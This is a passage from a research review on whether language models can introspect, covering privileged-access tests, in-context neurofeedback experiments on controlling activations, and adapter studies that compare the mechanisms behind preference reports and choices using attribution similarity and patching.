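Singh and colleagues therefore require that the input carry little information about the label and the hidden states carry a lot. Taken literally, no label could meet this requirement, because the input determines the hidden states and so contains at least as much information about the label as they do. So the requirement must also limit an outsider's computation, in the same way as Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access. A classifier that reads two embeddings uses almost no computation, so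 if it had failed, a more powerful outsider might still have succeeded.

Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the model relied on the same clues as the classifier, since two predictors that are each right half the time may be right about different questions. It would help to know whether the model still beats chance on the questions the classifier gets wrong. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a better version of the test that only a model with privileged access could pass.

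### Evidence from the original researchers

In one of several checks that bear on this objection, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues presented the false claim differently in the examples than in the test questions, so the model couldn't just learn that Britannica goes with a certain label. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 47% in the usual version. But the input to Singh and colleagues' classifiers didn't include how the claim was presented, so this check doesn't answer their objection.

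Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a more relevant test, which compared two models. From 1,000 cases, they selected 356 in which Llama and Gemma had different belief-dominance patterns for the same question, and had each model predict both sets of labels. Each model predicted its own labels better. A rule that linked the input to the labels in the same way for both models couldn't produce this result.

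However, all 356 cases differ in the same direction, with strong scores for Gemma and near-zero scores for Llama. A tendency to favor certain labels could explain some of each model's advantage on its own labels, and so could silent answering.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a test that alters activations. They added a vector for the prompt's answer while Gemma read the question, and its share of "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Adding a vector for something unrelated had little effect. Singh and colleagues reply that a model may calculate the label directly from the names in the question, in which case changing its representation of a name would change the label without any monitoring. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift, and add that the vector and the labels aren't independent because the same method produced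 both. They still regard their results as supportive evidence of monitoring, but say that confirming it would require studying the mechanism.

### Changing the state without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. After seeing the labeled examples, a model had to imitate one of the labels, either while writing a new sentence or while processing one the researchers supplied. The activations moved in the requested direction in both cases, but much less with a supplied sentence.

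*In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that neither version requires access to internal states. When the model writes its own sentence, it can write an obviously kind one because the examples with that label were kind. If the sentence is supplied instead, the model may still be preparing to write a kind one, and that preparation could show up in its activations.

The paper sets a stricter condition. The measured quantity must be one that the model could in principle access but that an observer could not work out from the model's input and output alone. To meet this condition, the researchers told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without saying what the score measured. A classifier scored the model's activations for positive sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions a higher score meant more of the quality, in others less, and in a third group the scores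 were random.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models at five layers, measuring both the classifier's output and the model's own judgment of the sentence (for example, positive or negative). Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction, but all the effects were small. More than half of the 45 came from the sentiment task, where the differences might not reflect control. Once the classifier rates a sentence as more positive than negative, the sessions that reward positivity show higher scores, and seeing high scores could make the model's activations more positive.

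*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) compared a model's control over its own activations with its control over another model's. The model wrote sentences to raise or lower scores computed from those activations, using 42 measurements, most of them chosen to have no obvious connection to the text. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the full range for ordinary sentences. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts. It had learned from the feedback which sentences worked, and it had no detectable advantage when the activations were its own.

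With a fixed sentence, seven of the ten models tested showed no control. For the other three, final scores in sessions that asked for high scores and sessions that asked for low ones differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points, after adjusting for the effect of random scores. Baldelli and colleagues count this as real but limited control, and take no position on whether it is introspection. These experiments test whether a model can change a state, which is different from reporting it. A model's response to the scores might happen to shift its activations without the model being able to say what shifted. The researchers don't yet know how receiving scores as text affects the way the model processes the sentence.

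## Testing whether a report and a decision share a mechanism

Random preference weights, unlike many of the labels in the previous section, can't be predicted from the input. Atkinson and colleagues, including Plunkett, repeated the experiment on such weights with open models so they could check inside the models whether the reports came from the preferences behind the choices. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They reason that a report is more likely to be grounded if it has the same immediate cause inside the model as the behavior it describes.

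### Accurate reports appear late in training

The researchers trained adapters on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. As before, the training examples did not include the preference weights, which the models reported in separate conversations.

All five models learned to choose well, and the weights recovered from their choices correlated at about 0.9 with the intended weights. Their reports were much less accurate. Before fine-tuning, most of the models' reports had been modestly accurate, probably because of common sense. That accuracy declined as training replaced the models' preferences with random ones, and only the largest model's reports began to recover.

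Atkinson and colleagues then tried 15 combinations of training settings for the largest model and kept the one with the best average score for choices and reports after 2,000 steps. The table compares two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

| Checkpoint | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
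| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model was trained to make choices but never to report its preferences. Its choices improved modestly, while its reports went from poor to very accurate. So a model can act on a preference fairly consistently and still be unable to report it accurately. The improvement in the reports doesn't show whether further training made the preference available to whatever produces them or added a separate description of the preference.

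The delay may also be particular to this model. When the researchers trained two sizes of Google's Gemma-4, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, gave accurate reports, and only with some settings. In those runs, the reports improved along with the choices. In the other runs that produced good choices, the reports never became accurate.

Allowing written reasoning during testing also kept the Qwen model's reports comparatively accurate throughout training, although the model had learned to choose without it. Perhaps the model worked through some imaginary choices and inferred its weights from them, as an outsider could. Or reasoning may have led the model to use common sense again in both its choices and its reports, so that they agreed for the same reason as before training. The researchers checked the effect of written reasoning in only one run.

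The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, so they tended to report the opposite of what they chose. If Prometheus's choices favored noisy hotels, such a model would tend to say that he had wanted quiet ones. A model whose reports were unrelated to its preferences should score about zero. If the negative scores aren't due to chance, these reports contain information about the preferences but reverse it, so a report could be grounded and still be wrong.

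### Where the adapter stores the preferences

The adapter adds weights to each of the large Qwen model's 64 layers. To find out which layers hold the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from the first, and tested the model's choices and reports along the way. They then did the same starting from the last layer. If the preferences were all at layer 40, removing the adapter from layers 1 to 39 would do little harm, but removing it from layer 40 as well would ruin the choices.

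The accurate checkpoint lost its preferences 5 to 6 layers earlier than the inaccurate one, so the preferences had moved toward the start of the network during training. A Gemma adapter that gave accurate reports also stored its preferences early. The researchers suggest that the original model already has a process for putting such information into words, and that this process can use a preference only if an earlier layer supplies it. For example, a process at layer 40 couldn't use a preference that enters at layer 50. The researchers don't explain why the preferences moved.

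Two checkpoints can differ in many ways besides where they store preferences, so the researchers also controlled the location directly. They used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 40 layers. It had failed to report accurately when they trained an adapter on all 40, so they trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35 layers. The models with adapters on the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much more accurate reports than those whose adapters also covered later layers. Their choices remained good, with correlations of at least 0.75.

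A smaller adapter might do better simply because it has fewer weights to train. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues reversed the experiment and trained only the later layers. The reports' correlations were then near zero or negative. Changing where the model could store its preferences changed the accuracy of its reports, which is good evidence that location matters. The result also suggests that the smaller models' scores may be negative partly because those models store their preferences only in later layers. The researchers call this speculative, and it doesn't explain why late storage would reverse a report.

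Earlier experiments on planted habits fit this account. When Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, the model described its attitude to risk best if that layer was near the middle of the network. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the best single layers were the 6th for insecure code, the 16th for the word game and the 19th for risk, all in the first half of their models.

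### Comparing the parts used for each task

Atkinson and colleagues next asked whether they could tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. They froze the two checkpoints of the large Qwen model and trained a small new adapter on top of each, for one character that was in neither checkpoint's training data. Both adapters in a pair had the same starting weights and training data. Each frozen checkpoint could already do the task, so the new adapter should have needed to learn little more than the character's preferences.

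The researchers kept a pair only if both models chose well and usually gave reports in the right format. The reports also had to score below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the late checkpoint. This left 32 pairs.

They scored each part of an adapter by attribution patching, which estimates how much the part contributes without switching it off separately. The method turns up the whole adapter from zero to full strength in seven steps and calculates

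score of a part = average over the steps of (what the part adds × the effect of a small change in it).

The "effect" is how far the change would move the model's predictions from those it makes with the full adapter. These predictions are the probabilities of "A" and "B" for the decision task, and of the digits and signs in the reported weights for the report task. Each part therefore gets one score for deciding and one for reporting.

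If aᵢ is the score of part i for deciding and bᵢ is its score for reporting, the attribution similarity is the cosine between the two lists:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

A similarity of 1 means that the two tasks depend on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 means that the two sets of scores are unrelated in this sense. Here is an invented example with three parts:

| Model | Scores for deciding | Scores for reporting | Similarity |
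|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 0 | (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Y | 0, 0, 5 | 3, 4, 0 | (0 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0 |

Both models use parts 1 and 2 to report. Model X also uses them to decide, while model Y uses part 3 to decide. Doubling all the scores for one task would not change the similarity, which depends only on the scores' proportions.

The real models differed in the same direction, but much less sharply:

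| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for deciding | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The difference in average similarity is 0.26 (95% confidence interval: 0.16 to 0.36). Both groups rely most on layer 38 for their reports, but in the inaccurate reporters the parts that matter most for decisions come 11 layers later, which fits the earlier results.

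With ten randomly chosen pairs, the difference was 0.21, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers selected the pairs. They used seven steps to calculate the scores. The difference was at least 0.26 with four or more steps but at most 0.10 with one to three, so the result does depend on using enough steps.

The two groups overlap considerably. If the similarities in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method distinguishes groups but not individual models.

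A bigger concern is that every accurate reporter is built on one checkpoint and every inaccurate reporter on the other. The difference holds for many characters across the 32 pairs, but all the pairs come from a single training run of the underlying model. Two thousand further steps of training might have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to the reports.

One experiment avoids this problem by using only the early checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others. Across 100 characters, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197 (interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues consider this an encouraging early result that can't stand on its own.

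### Switching on the parts found with the other task

Attribution scores are estimates, so two tasks can appear to share parts that do little in either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found a related problem when they compared methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behavior. A method can identify mostly the right parts, but those parts may still fail to reproduce the behavior on their own. They conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for testing what the parts do.

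Atkinson and colleagues therefore added a direct test:

1. Score an adapter's weight matrices (the grids of numbers it adds to the model) on one task, such as deciding.
2. Switch on only the k matrices with the highest scores.
3. Give the model the other task, in this case reporting.
4. Measure how much of the full adapter's effect returns.

They calculate the last figure as

share recovered = 1 − D(full, k matrices) / D(full, none),

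where D measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Suppose the predictions with and without the adapter differ by 2.0, and switching on ten matrices reduces the difference to 0.5. Those ten have recovered 75% of the effect.

The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. This result is better evidence of a common mechanism than the similarity score, because the researchers found the matrices using one task and then showed that the same matrices affect the other.

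Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in the accurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues take this as a further sign that the two tasks share weights. But these adapters might also be more redundant, so that almost any selection of their matrices would restore much of the effect. Testing the selected matrices on the task used to choose them would help separate the two explanations. If the accurate reporters needed far fewer matrices on that task too, part of their advantage would not come from shared weights.

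### One stored preference could serve both tasks

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* recommends avoiding the problem by finding an intervention that could produce a correct report only through the state itself. Fine-tuning doesn't meet this condition, but Atkinson and colleagues still use it to create the preferences, and then look for the connection inside the model.

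If the adapter stored a preference in one place and a description of it in another, deciding and reporting should depend on different parts. Overlap between the parts therefore makes this simple form of bypassing less likely, but doesn't rule it out, since a single part might contribute to both a preference and a separate description. The average similarity is also only 0.34, so many parts could serve only one task.

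A more direct test would change the preference instead of removing it. Researchers could replace the shared parts with the corresponding parts of an adapter for a character who likes quiet hotels. If the model then chose quiet hotels and reported a preference for quiet, that would show that its report depends on the same parts as its choices.

Even that result would not show that the model monitors its decisions. A person might shop from a list and later read it aloud when someone asks what they wanted. Their answer is correct and depends on the same list that guided their shopping, but they didn't have to observe themselves shopping to give it. Similarly, a model might store the fact that Prometheus likes noise and use it both to choose hotels and to report a weight for noise. It might also use that fact to answer questions about Prometheus in the third person, in which case its knowledge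 would be about a character more than about itself.

Wang and colleagues used a single vector to change both a model's choices and its description of itself, which shows that one mechanism can influence both. An attribution test would presumably find that the two tasks share parts of the model, but the vector's effect is not evidence that the model observes its choices.

Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction using computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. Two functions in an ordinary program can read the same value without either representing what the other does. Their attribution similarity would be high, so attribution similarity can't show second-order computation.

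The measure also tests accuracy only indirectly. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity sufficient evidence that a report is accurate. This seems too strong, because the same parts could produce a decision and a reversed report of it. Measuring similarity in the models with negative scores would test this. Atkinson and colleagues are more cautious about low similarity, which some models with accurate reports had. These models might be "correct confabulators," whose reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. Or the similarity score might be too noisy to detect a mechanism that the report and decision share.

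### Evidence from a different task

Guo and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in the Qwen3-8B model they had trained to predict how removing a hint would change its answers. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of them. They then copied activations from one question into the other, at one layer and one word at a time, and separately recorded how much this shifted the model's answer and its explanation.

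Where copying activations strongly affected the answer, it also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the added term for keeping behavior stable, and 0.20 in the original model. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question, but the original model's low correlation suggests that most of the connection came from training.

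This comparison uses the answer the model gives with the hint, but the explanation is about what would happen without it. When Guo and colleagues used the answer without the hint instead, the shifts were correlated only when they copied activations from the question where removing the hint mattered into the one where it didn't. They don't know why copying in the other direction showed no correlation. They had trained the model on explanations, so that training may have created the connection. Atkinson's models weren't trained on reports, so the parts shared by their reports and decisions are harder to attribute to such training.

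### How far the method reaches

Atkinson and colleagues switch off, freeze and scale parts of the adapters, but they do this to study the mechanism, not to create the preference that the model reports. The method depends on adapters because an adapter keeps what the model has just learned separate from everything else, which lets researchers vary its strength from zero to full and measure the effect. A preference that a model acquired during its original training is spread through the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of hotels, so researchers would first have to find another way to isolate it.

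They would also need reports of known accuracy to learn what level of similarity to expect. In principle, the score could then help assess reports that nobody can check or even read, such as those in an unfamiliar code. But Atkinson and colleagues have calculated it only for preferences that follow a simple formula with five weights, in one family of models. Results from one kind of self-report may not carry over to another. Bozoukov and colleagues compared the vectors that made a Qwen model describe its attitude to risk with those that made it describe its insecure code, and found cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. When they removed from the risk vectors whatever these shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of the answers about risk were still self-aware, so the model didn't seem to rely on a common mechanism for describing itself.
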